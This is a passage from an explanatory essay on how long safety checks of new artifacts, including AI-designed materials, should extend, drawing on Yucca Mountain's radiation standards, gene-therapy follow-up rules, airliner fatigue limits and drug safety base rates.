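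They answer the charge of excessive caution by noting that many highly persistent chemicals have caused serious damage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scientists and regulators pay most attention to chemicals that cause trouble, so the known cases can't show what share of all persistent chemicals is harmful. The argument from reversibility is stronger. If a short-lived chemical turns out to be dangerous, it soon disappears after a ban, but a quarter of a chemical with a five-year half-life remains ten years after one.

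For the liner, it makes sense to apply the rule only to what escapes, because the polymer has to last but the additive and any fragments don't once they are in a river. The EU's restriction on microplastics follows a similar logic. According to the text on EUR-Lex, it targets polymers that share features including small size and extreme persistence, and the original proposal excluded degradable and water-soluble ones.

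EU rules for most other substances still require a second worrying property, such as being toxic or building up in living things. According to CosmeticOBS's *New hazard classes in CLP*, new hazard labels of this kind apply to substances from 1 May 2025 and to mixtures from 1 May 2026.

Persistence is easier to test for than every possible harm, but the data are often missing. The German Environment Agency's guidance, Umweltbundesamt (2023), describes an assessment of 13,405 registered chemical structures for a combination of persistence, mobility in water and toxicity. The assessors could not reach a final conclusion for 67 per cent of them, mostly because they had too little data. A substance that an AI system has just invented would have no existing data, so somebody would have to measure its half-life before relying on this rule.

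Artifacts that copy themselves need a different limit. Suppose each organism leaves R surviving copies on average. If R is below 1, the expected total number of organisms descended from one released organism, including the original, is:

*1 / (1 − R)*

The total is 2 when R = 0.5 and 100 when R = 0.99. If R is above 1, the population can grow until it runs out of food or space. A proof that R stays below 1 would therefore replace a simulation of the distant future, but it would have to cover mutants as well as the original design.

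Ammann suggests a comparable shortcut for viruses, which is to check whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect people. She offers this in reply to critics who say that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the entire human body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not detect harm to crops or animals.

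### Inspecting often enough

Regular inspection can let an artifact stay in use beyond its original check, as long as failure gives some warning. The inspections have to be closer together than what maintenance engineers call the P-F interval, the time from the first detectable sign of failure to the failure.

Suppose that a liner's barrier coat begins to break down. The laboratory can detect the leak once the additive reaches 20 per cent of its limit, and the concentration then doubles every three months. To reach the limit it has to rise fivefold, which takes:

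*3 × log₂ 5 ≈ 7 months*

With yearly inspections, the chance that one falls within those seven months is 7/12, or about 58 per cent. Inspections every six months would always detect the leak before the concentration reached the limit, but possibly only a month before. If the company needs two months to get the results and take the tank out of service, it has to inspect at least every five months.

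The laboratory may also miss a leak. Inspecting every two and a half months would give the company two chances to find it in time. If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of missing the leak and the errors are independent, the chance of missing it twice is 1 per cent. The errors would not be independent if a sensor were badly placed, because it would probably miss the leak both times.

The right inspection interval depends on how quickly damage develops after it becomes detectable, and little on how long the liner lasts. A liner that fails after forty years needs inspections just as often as one that fails after four, if both give seven months' warning. But the speed of the damage is also a prediction. If the concentration doubles every month instead, the warning time falls to 2.3 months. The company needs two months of that to respond, so it would have to inspect about every ten days.

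Some failures give no useful warning. A software counter works correctly until it overflows, and an Alloy 600 tube can be used for years before a crack appears. Inspectors can deal with these failures only if they know what to measure, such as the counter's value.

### When nobody can end the artifact's life

All these methods require somebody to keep control of the artifact, and publishing its design removes that control. If the plans for John Wentworth's imagined fusion generator came with a one-year licence, anyone who had downloaded them could still build it after the licence expired. The designer could include an automatic cut-off, but people who can build the machine from plans might also be able to leave the cut-off out. An expiry date is more useful for a design that only a few factories can make, because a regulator can inspect those factories.

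Cousins and colleagues note that dispersed substances can feasibly be cleaned up only in heavily contaminated places, and that clean-up is impossible for most of the environment, including the oceans. Even limited clean-up is expensive. They cite an estimate that contamination by polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of persistent industrial chemicals, cost the European Union up to €75.3 billion between 1971 and 2018. Exposure to such a substance continues after permission to sell it expires, so any limit on how long the substance lasts has to be part of its design before the first release.

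Living artifacts can evolve to escape a limit. Suppose engineers give a microbe a genetic switch that kills it when they add a certain chemical. In a population of a trillion cells, if one cell in a million has a broken switch, a million cells survive. They pass the broken switch to their descendants, so the chemical won't work a second time. A second, independent switch with the same failure rate would reduce the expected number of survivors to one, but one cell can be enough to start a new population.

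Other systems are easy to switch off but too important to lose. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. A backup for a city's electricity grid or water supply might have to work for months, and is likely to deteriorate if nobody uses it, as staff who know the old system leave and spare parts run out. A regulator may then do more immediate harm by refusing to renew the AI system's permission than by renewing it without a valid proof. To keep refusal a workable option, the city would have to maintain the old system and regularly practise switching to it, even in years when the new one works well.

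## How should a verification horizon be chosen and defended?

A good verification horizon T extends past the time when the risk peaks, or past the longest known delay before harm appears, but no further than the evidence supports. US regulators have applied these rules to nuclear waste, gene therapies and ageing airliners. None of them accounts for harm from a mechanism that nobody modelled, so anyone defending T also needs a separate estimate of that risk.

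### The peak of the risk: Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, the only candidate site for burying the country's most radioactive waste. The plan was to seal the waste in metal containers about 1,000 feet underground, where the metal and the rock would keep water away from it. The containers would eventually corrode, so the highest radiation doses to people nearby would probably come long after burial.

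Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its safety standard on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 the Academy reported that the risk might not peak for tens or hundreds of thousands of years, and that it saw no scientific basis for stopping the assessment at 10,000 years. It thought modellers could assess most of the site's physical behaviour for about a million years, because the geology should stay stable for that long. It advised applying the safety standard to the time of greatest risk within that period.

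EPA still chose 10,000 years. Its 2001 rule limited the dose to someone living near the site to 15 millirem a year during that period. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 300 a year from natural sources.) The Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, also had to calculate the peak dose expected after that period, but the rule set no limit on it.

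*Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, sets out EPA's reasons for choosing 10,000 years. EPA appealed partly to precedent. It used 10,000 years for other long-lived waste, as did many foreign programmes, and no regulator had ever enforced a limit at the time of the peak. It also argued that a shorter period focuses attention on things people can control, such as repository design, and that longer projections are very uncertain because nobody knows what the climate or people's habits will be. The Department of Energy called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

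The court struck down the 10,000-year limit because the law required EPA's standard to be consistent with the Academy's advice, and the Academy had expressly rejected that figure. The judges added that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the peak and then adjusted for policy concerns. As EPA notes in its summary, the court did not find the standard unsafe, so the ruling doesn't establish that every horizon must reach the peak. The Academy's objection is more general. If all the containers had failed in year 12,000, the repository would still have met EPA's limit, however much radiation then escaped.

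EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) limits radiation doses to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years after burial and 100 millirem a year from then until one million years. The agency had first proposed 350 millirem for the later period, but most commenters on that figure opposed it. Many said it was far above any earlier standard and unfair to future generations.

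EPA also changed which simulation result it would compare with the limit. It had proposed the median, or middle result, because a few extreme results can distort an average. The final rule uses the mean, so unlikely but very high doses can affect the outcome. Suppose that 90 of 100 simulated futures give a dose of 20 millirem and the other ten give 1,000. The median is 20, which is under the 100-millirem limit, but the mean is 118, which exceeds it.

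EPA's main reason for the looser limit was that projections over hundreds of thousands of years deserve less confidence and cannot distinguish small differences in risk. That is an odd reason to accept a higher dose, since the true dose could as easily be above the projection as below it. Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, made the better argument that the model already assumed someone would always live where the contaminated groundwater was worst, so a strict limit for a million years risked adding one cautious assumption to another.

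International bodies recommend limiting a person's total radiation exposure from man-made sources to 100 millirem a year, with exceptions such as medical treatment. EPA gave the whole allowance to Yucca Mountain because other sources near the site were negligible. Commenters objected that new sources could appear, which seems quite likely over a million years.

No one can predict how people will live that far ahead. The Academy thought forecasts of human activity were reasonable for a few hundred years at most. EPA therefore assumed a person who lives as people in the nearby Amargosa Valley do today. The calculation tests the repository under these fixed conditions and does not forecast anyone's actual dose. Some countries gave such calculations less weight the further ahead they extended. According to EPA, France applied its limit strictly for 10,000 years and used it only as a reference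 value afterwards, while Sweden required a numerical test for the first 1,000 years. In 2008 only Switzerland had a numerical standard that covered as long as a million years.

The hazard would outlast even a million-year horizon. The waste would include neptunium-237, which has a half-life of more than two million years, so over 70 per cent of any given amount would remain at the horizon. The horizon is set at a million years because no one can rely on the geology much beyond that.

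Extending the horizon also affects which events a modeller can safely leave out. EPA's rules let the Department of Energy ignore any event with less than a one-in-100-million chance per year. Such an event has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over 10,000 years, but up to a 1 per cent chance over a million years. EPA also proposed ignoring processes that had no significant effect in the first 10,000 years, but made an exception for general corrosion of the containers, which was certain to happen and would matter more later.

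The water company could work in the same order as the Academy, first running a rough simulation of the liner's whole life to find when the concentration in the water peaks, and then asking for a proof that extends past that date.

The United States still has no repository. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in June 2008, but *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) reports that the project remains stalled and that waste sits at 80 sites. The government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments. The White House now wants to store waste in willing states (Northey and Camacho, 2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*). *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) describes a bill that would rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. The longer horizon probably isn't the main cause of the delay, because Nevada was already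 fighting the project when the limit was 10,000 years.

### The known delay of the mechanism: gene therapy

A gene therapy often uses a vector, such as a modified virus, to carry a gene into a patient's cells. Some vectors insert the gene into the cell's DNA at more or less random places. If the inserted gene lands beside a gene that controls growth, it may switch that gene on and start a cancer that appears years later. Patients in more than one trial have developed leukaemia after treatment with cells modified this way.

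FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, bases the length of follow-up on what the product does in the body:

| Type of product | Reason for concern | Recommended follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors that insert into the genome | may disrupt a gene or activate a cancer gene | 15 years |
| Genome editors | may also change the wrong stretch of DNA | up to 15 years |
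| Herpesvirus vectors | can lie dormant and reactivate | up to 15 years |
| Microbes that can persist | may cause a late infection | up to 15 years |
| Adeno-associated virus (AAV) vectors | can stay active for years, but rarely insert | up to 5 years |

For many other products, a company first asks whether the product persists in the body. If animal tests show that it soon disappears, the risk of delayed harm is low and follow-up may be unnecessary. If it persists, the company asks whether it alters the genome or can reactivate after lying dormant. A company that doesn't know whether its product persists should test this in animals or assume that it does. A company can later ask to change the follow-up period if the evidence supports it.

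These periods begin when patients receive the treatment, so nobody has to wait 15 years for approval. The gene therapy Skysona shows what this arrangement can and can't do. In September 2022 the FDA approved it for boys aged 4 to 17 with early, active cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the brain's white matter. Doctors add a working gene to the patient's own blood stem cells, using a vector that inserts into the genome.

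When Skysona was approved, 3 of the 67 boys treated in trials had developed a blood cancer. Two years later seven had, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA considers 'regulatory action' for bluebird's Skysona after blood cancer reports*, and the latest diagnosis had come 7 years and 8 months after treatment. By July 2025 the count was ten, or 15 per cent, with delays ranging from 14 months to 10 years (FDA, 2025). One boy died from the treatment for his cancer.

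BioSpace's *Bluebird's Gene Therapy Skysona Under FDA Safety Probe for Hematologic Malignancies* reports that researchers linked the cancers to vector insertions in cancer genes and to further mutations that built up afterwards. The drug's label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, attributes the cancers to the treatment. Regulators knew the mechanism in advance and had chosen a follow-up period that suited it. A five-year period would have missed at least two of the ten cases. But regulators had underestimated, or at least could not yet see, how many patients the mechanism would affect.

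Ten years may not be the longest delay either. The longest recorded delay can't exceed how long doctors have been watching, so it tends to grow with follow-up, as it did between 2024 and 2025. While it is still growing, it gives only a lower limit for T. The FDA requires a 15-year safety study of Skysona, but it also advises lifelong monitoring for everyone treated, with blood counts at least every three months.

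In August 2025 the agency restricted Skysona to patients who have no matched donor for a stem-cell transplant. That protects future patients, but nobody can remove the inserted genes from the boys who already carry them. Making those boys wait for 15 years of evidence would still have been far worse for many, because the untreated disease often kills within a few years. A statement quoted by CGTLive puts four-year survival in the trials at 81 per cent, counting as survivors only those with no major disability, no blood cancer and no referral for a donor transplant.

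The shorter period for AAV vectors may also prove too short. *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma* (McKenzie, 2026) describes tumours in patients who had an AAV gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The reports don't show that the therapy caused the tumours, and some would be likely anyway among thousands of treated children. But Zolgensma has been on sale since 2019, so a five-year period has already ended for the first patients to receive it commercially. If investigators find a causal link, they will need to know what happened to those patients after year five.

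FDA hasn't settled on longer monitoring periods for everyone. FDA Law Blog's *Strengthening Postapproval Monitoring* (2025) notes that the agency's newer draft guidance still relies on the 2020 document, and that some products may need monitoring for the patient's lifetime. Companies have complained that 15 years is hard to manage. Pink Sheet's *Shorter Gene Therapy Postmarket Studies 'On The Table'* reports that an FDA official was considering more efficient studies.

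### The end of the evidence: ageing airliners

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof in flight, and a flight attendant died. Every flight pressurises the cabin and stretches its skin, which can start tiny cracks at many neighbouring rivet holes. If the cracks join up, the skin can tear open. Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 1989 report, the Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, although Boeing had designed the type for 75,000. Boeing had tested a section of fuselage for 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the intended life. But that section was new and its joints were sound, so the test did not reproduce the failed glue and corroded metal that led to the cracks in the Aloha aircraft.

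A 2010 Federal Aviation Administration rule requires manufacturers of large airliners to set a "limit of validity". This is the number of flights or flight hours for which tests, analysis and service experience show that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. An airline may not fly an aircraft past the limit unless the agency approves an extension based on new evidence. The limit is set where the existing evidence ends, so nobody has to show that the aircraft would become dangerous on the next flight.

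A related rule lets a new aircraft type enter service before its fatigue test is finished. Until the test ends, no aircraft of that type may make more than half as many flights as the test has simulated. If the test has simulated 40,000 flights, for example, no airliner may exceed 20,000. This rarely restricts airlines, because a test rig can simulate a flight much faster than an airline can make one.

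The water company could use the same rule by aging some liners in warm water and requiring the oldest sample's equivalent age to be at least twice the age of the oldest liner in service. If the samples aged five times as fast as the liners, the company could start installing liners six months after the test began and satisfy the rule by a wide margin. The method works only if heat speeds up whatever eventually makes a liner fail.

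A limit of validity covers only the type of damage the manufacturer set it for. In April 2011 a hole opened in the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737 that had made fewer than 40,000 flights. Investigators traced the cracks to a panel that workers had installed badly during manufacture. A limit based on correctly built aircraft would not have prevented the accident.

### How often do problems appear late?

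Drugs provide a useful base rate because regulators approve many of them and keep records for years afterwards. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. They counted a drug as affected if its maker withdrew it for safety reasons, or if the FDA added a boxed warning (its most serious kind) or issued a safety communication about a new problem.

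By that measure, 71 of the 222 drugs (32 per cent) had a safety problem that emerged after approval. The first problem emerged a median of 4.2 years after approval, and in a quarter of cases it took more than six years. Problems were more common among biologics (medicines made from living cells), psychiatric drugs, drugs with accelerated approval and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline.

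Makers withdrew only three of the 222 drugs, or 1.4 per cent, so it doesn't follow that a third of new drugs are too dangerous to use. The evidence turned out to be missing something important more than 20 times as often as approval turned out to be a mistake. Anyone who quotes a base rate for late harm should say which of these it measures.

The delay also has two causes. Some side effects take years to develop. Others happen quickly but are so rare that a trial is unlikely to include a single case. Many trials that lead to approval have fewer than 1,000 patients, whereas millions may later take the drug. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000 within a week, enrolling more patients would help reveal it, but running a small trial for ten years instead of one would do little.

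### Adding up the risk

The cases suggest how to defend a horizon. The total risk is at most the sum of three parts:

*P(harm ever) ≤ P(harm by time T, according to the model) + P(harm after time T, according to the model) + P(the model omits a relevant mechanism)*

Any harm either comes from something in the model and happens before or after T, or comes from something the model leaves out. The sum is an upper limit because it treats every relevant omission as certain to cause harm. Conditions outside the scope of the check, such as a cleaning product nobody considered, belong in the third part.

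Suppose that for the tank liner the three parts are 0.1, 0.4 and 2 per cent. These values are invented, but they show where extra effort would help:

| Evidence | Before T | After T | Omitted mechanism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year simulation | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Ten-year simulation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Simulation of unlimited length | 0.1% | 0 | 2% | 2.1% |
| One-year simulation, with better evidence about omissions | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.5% |

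A longer simulation reduces only the tail probability, the chance that the first harm comes after T. Even a simulation that ran forever would reduce the total by less than a fifth, while halving the chance of an omitted mechanism would reduce it by two-fifths.

The first column stays at 0.1 per cent only if the simulation finds no further risk in the added years. Any risk it does find moves from the second column to the first, and the total may hardly change. The company would still benefit, because it could reject the liner or correct the recipe. If the company can't bound the tail at all, as with a liner that may wear out at some unknown age, the second column could be far larger than 0.4 per cent, and a longer check would be the obvious place to start.

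The balance also changes if most omissions are harmless. If only one relevant omission in ten would ever lead to harm, the third part falls to 0.2 per cent and the total to 0.7 per cent. The tail then makes up more than half of the total. So before the company pays for a longer simulation, it needs a rough idea of how often its models leave out something relevant and how often those omissions would lead to harm.

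### What could justify the 2 per cent?

Evidence for the verification horizon has to come from outside the simulation, because no run of the same equations can show what they leave out.

A record of earlier designs would be the most direct evidence. If the company's modellers had certified 150 similar liners, and none had revealed an unmodelled harm over its full life, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that the chance of an omission was at most 2 per cent. For someone with no prior opinion of the modellers, 48 such liners would be enough to give a best estimate of 2 per cent. Few companies have 48 comparable designs with complete histories, and there may be none for an unfamiliar polymer from an AI system.

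Without such a record, the company should probably start from a broader base rate and explain any departure from it. Two per cent is close to the share of new drugs that their makers withdrew, but only a sixteenth of the share that had any new safety problem. To defend two per cent, the company would have to argue that a liner is simpler than a human body, or that a liner harms people only if it fails as badly as a withdrawn drug.

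Measurements on real liners can reveal that the model is missing something, even if they don't identify it. Suppose a sample loses five grams in a year, but the substances in the model account for only four. Either the measurements are wrong or something else is getting into the water. An old liner from another tank is even better for finding such gaps, because it has been exposed to detergents, heatwaves and careless workers that researchers would not have thought to include in a laboratory test.

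Two independent teams can also help to estimate how many mechanisms remain unlisted. Suppose that one team lists 20 ways in which the liner could degrade, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all mechanisms, the total is about:

*15 / 0.6 = 25*

Together the teams listed 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 mechanisms, so about two are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method underestimates the total if both teams find the same easy mechanisms and miss the same hard ones, which is likely if they trained on the same textbooks or use the same AI system. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that a list is incomplete than that it is complete.

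The company could also test its modellers by giving them only what engineers knew about an old material when it first went on sale, then checking whether their model includes the mechanism that later caused problems. Alloy 600 would make a good test case, but it would be hard to test an AI system fairly if it had already read about the alloy's cracking.

### When is more evidence worth the wait?

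The basic difficulty, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is expensive and slow. The usual response is to demand more evidence before release, especially if the harm would be irreversible.

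Waiting has victims too, and a short calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that the old tank linings make 50 people ill every year, and that the new liner would prevent this. Another five years of tests would have a 1 per cent chance of exposing a mechanism that would otherwise have caused harm after release. The tests cost 5 × 50 = 250 illnesses. If the mechanism would make L people ill, the tests prevent 0.01 × L illnesses on average, so they are worthwhile when:

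*0.01 × L > 250, or L > 25,000*

The size of L depends mainly on whether the company can undo the release. If it could detect the problem and remove every liner within a year, L might be a few hundred, and waiting would do more harm than good. If the liner released a persistent chemical into groundwater, people might drink it for decades, and L could easily pass 25,000.

Wide release is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. Doubling the number of tanks doubles the harm from a bad liner, but it also doubles the illness that a good liner would prevent, so the number of tanks alone doesn't change which is larger. The case for waiting is stronger if harm grows faster than the number of copies, which could happen if every town used the same liner and none had clean water to share when it failed. Wide release is also a good reason to install the liners in stages, although the last towns to get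 them would have to keep their old linings longer.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A boy whose brain disease progresses while regulators wait for better data does not recover when the data arrive. Leaving nuclear waste at 80 sites is also a decision about long-term safety, since the waste is just as radioactive there. A fair assessment would compare Yucca Mountain with what would otherwise happen to the waste, which a strict million-year standard for the repository does not address.

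These calculations can also look more precise than the evidence justifies. EPA argued in 2001 that a figure for the distant future isn't reliable enough for a regulatory decision just because a model can produce it. That is a good reason not to report the liner's risk as "2.5 per cent". If the chance of an omission could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 per cent, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 8.5 per cent. The company should report that range and show the three parts separately, so that the guess about omissions doesn't look as precise as the simulation result.

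Uncertainty about later years is a poor reason to leave them out of a check. Stopping at year one because year ten is hard to predict amounts to assuming that the risk in year ten is zero, which is a more precise estimate than an uncertain forecast would give.

### Who should have to prove what?

On a precautionary view, the designer must show that the whole sum is acceptably small, and any remaining doubt counts against release. The limit of validity follows this view, since an airliner that reaches it stays on the ground until someone provides new evidence. So does the FDA's advice to assume that a gene therapy persists unless tests show otherwise. This is a fair starting point because the designer usually knows the most about the artifact and profits from it.

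The opposing view is that anyone who wants to delay a useful design should have to name a plausible mechanism of harm and show that waiting would do less harm than release. Nobody can prove that a model omits nothing, so a designer who had to prove it could never release anything, and people would keep drinking from the old tanks.

The calculation of the harm from delay suggests dividing the burden of proof. The designer should always have to prove the first two parts of the sum, because they follow from the designer's own model. This will also get easier if AI systems make proofs easier to produce. Who bears the burden for the third part should depend on whether anyone can reverse the release. If the company can remove the new liners quickly and the old ones are making people ill, it is reasonable to require the company to present its evidence about omissions and pay for monitoring. It would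 then be reasonable to require a critic to name a specific danger before a regulator stops the project.

Critics should not have to name the danger of a release that nobody can reverse, such as a persistent chemical or a self-copying microbe. Before 1974, a critic of chlorofluorocarbons could not have explained how they would damage the ozone layer. The designer should have to show, with evidence from outside the simulation, that the simulation is unlikely to have left anything out or that the effects of any omissions would be limited. Without such evidence, the regulator should refuse permission unless doing without the design would cause severe harm.

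Whoever is responsible for follow-up must also be able to sustain it for long enough. A company may promise 15 years of monitoring and go bankrupt after four. Citeline's *Gene/Cell Therapies* reports that the FDA wants developers to plan and fund follow-up that will continue even if they go out of business. A water company that buys a 30-year liner from a start-up should ask for the same. For example, the start-up could pay the cost of inspections and removal into a separate fund before the first liner is installed.
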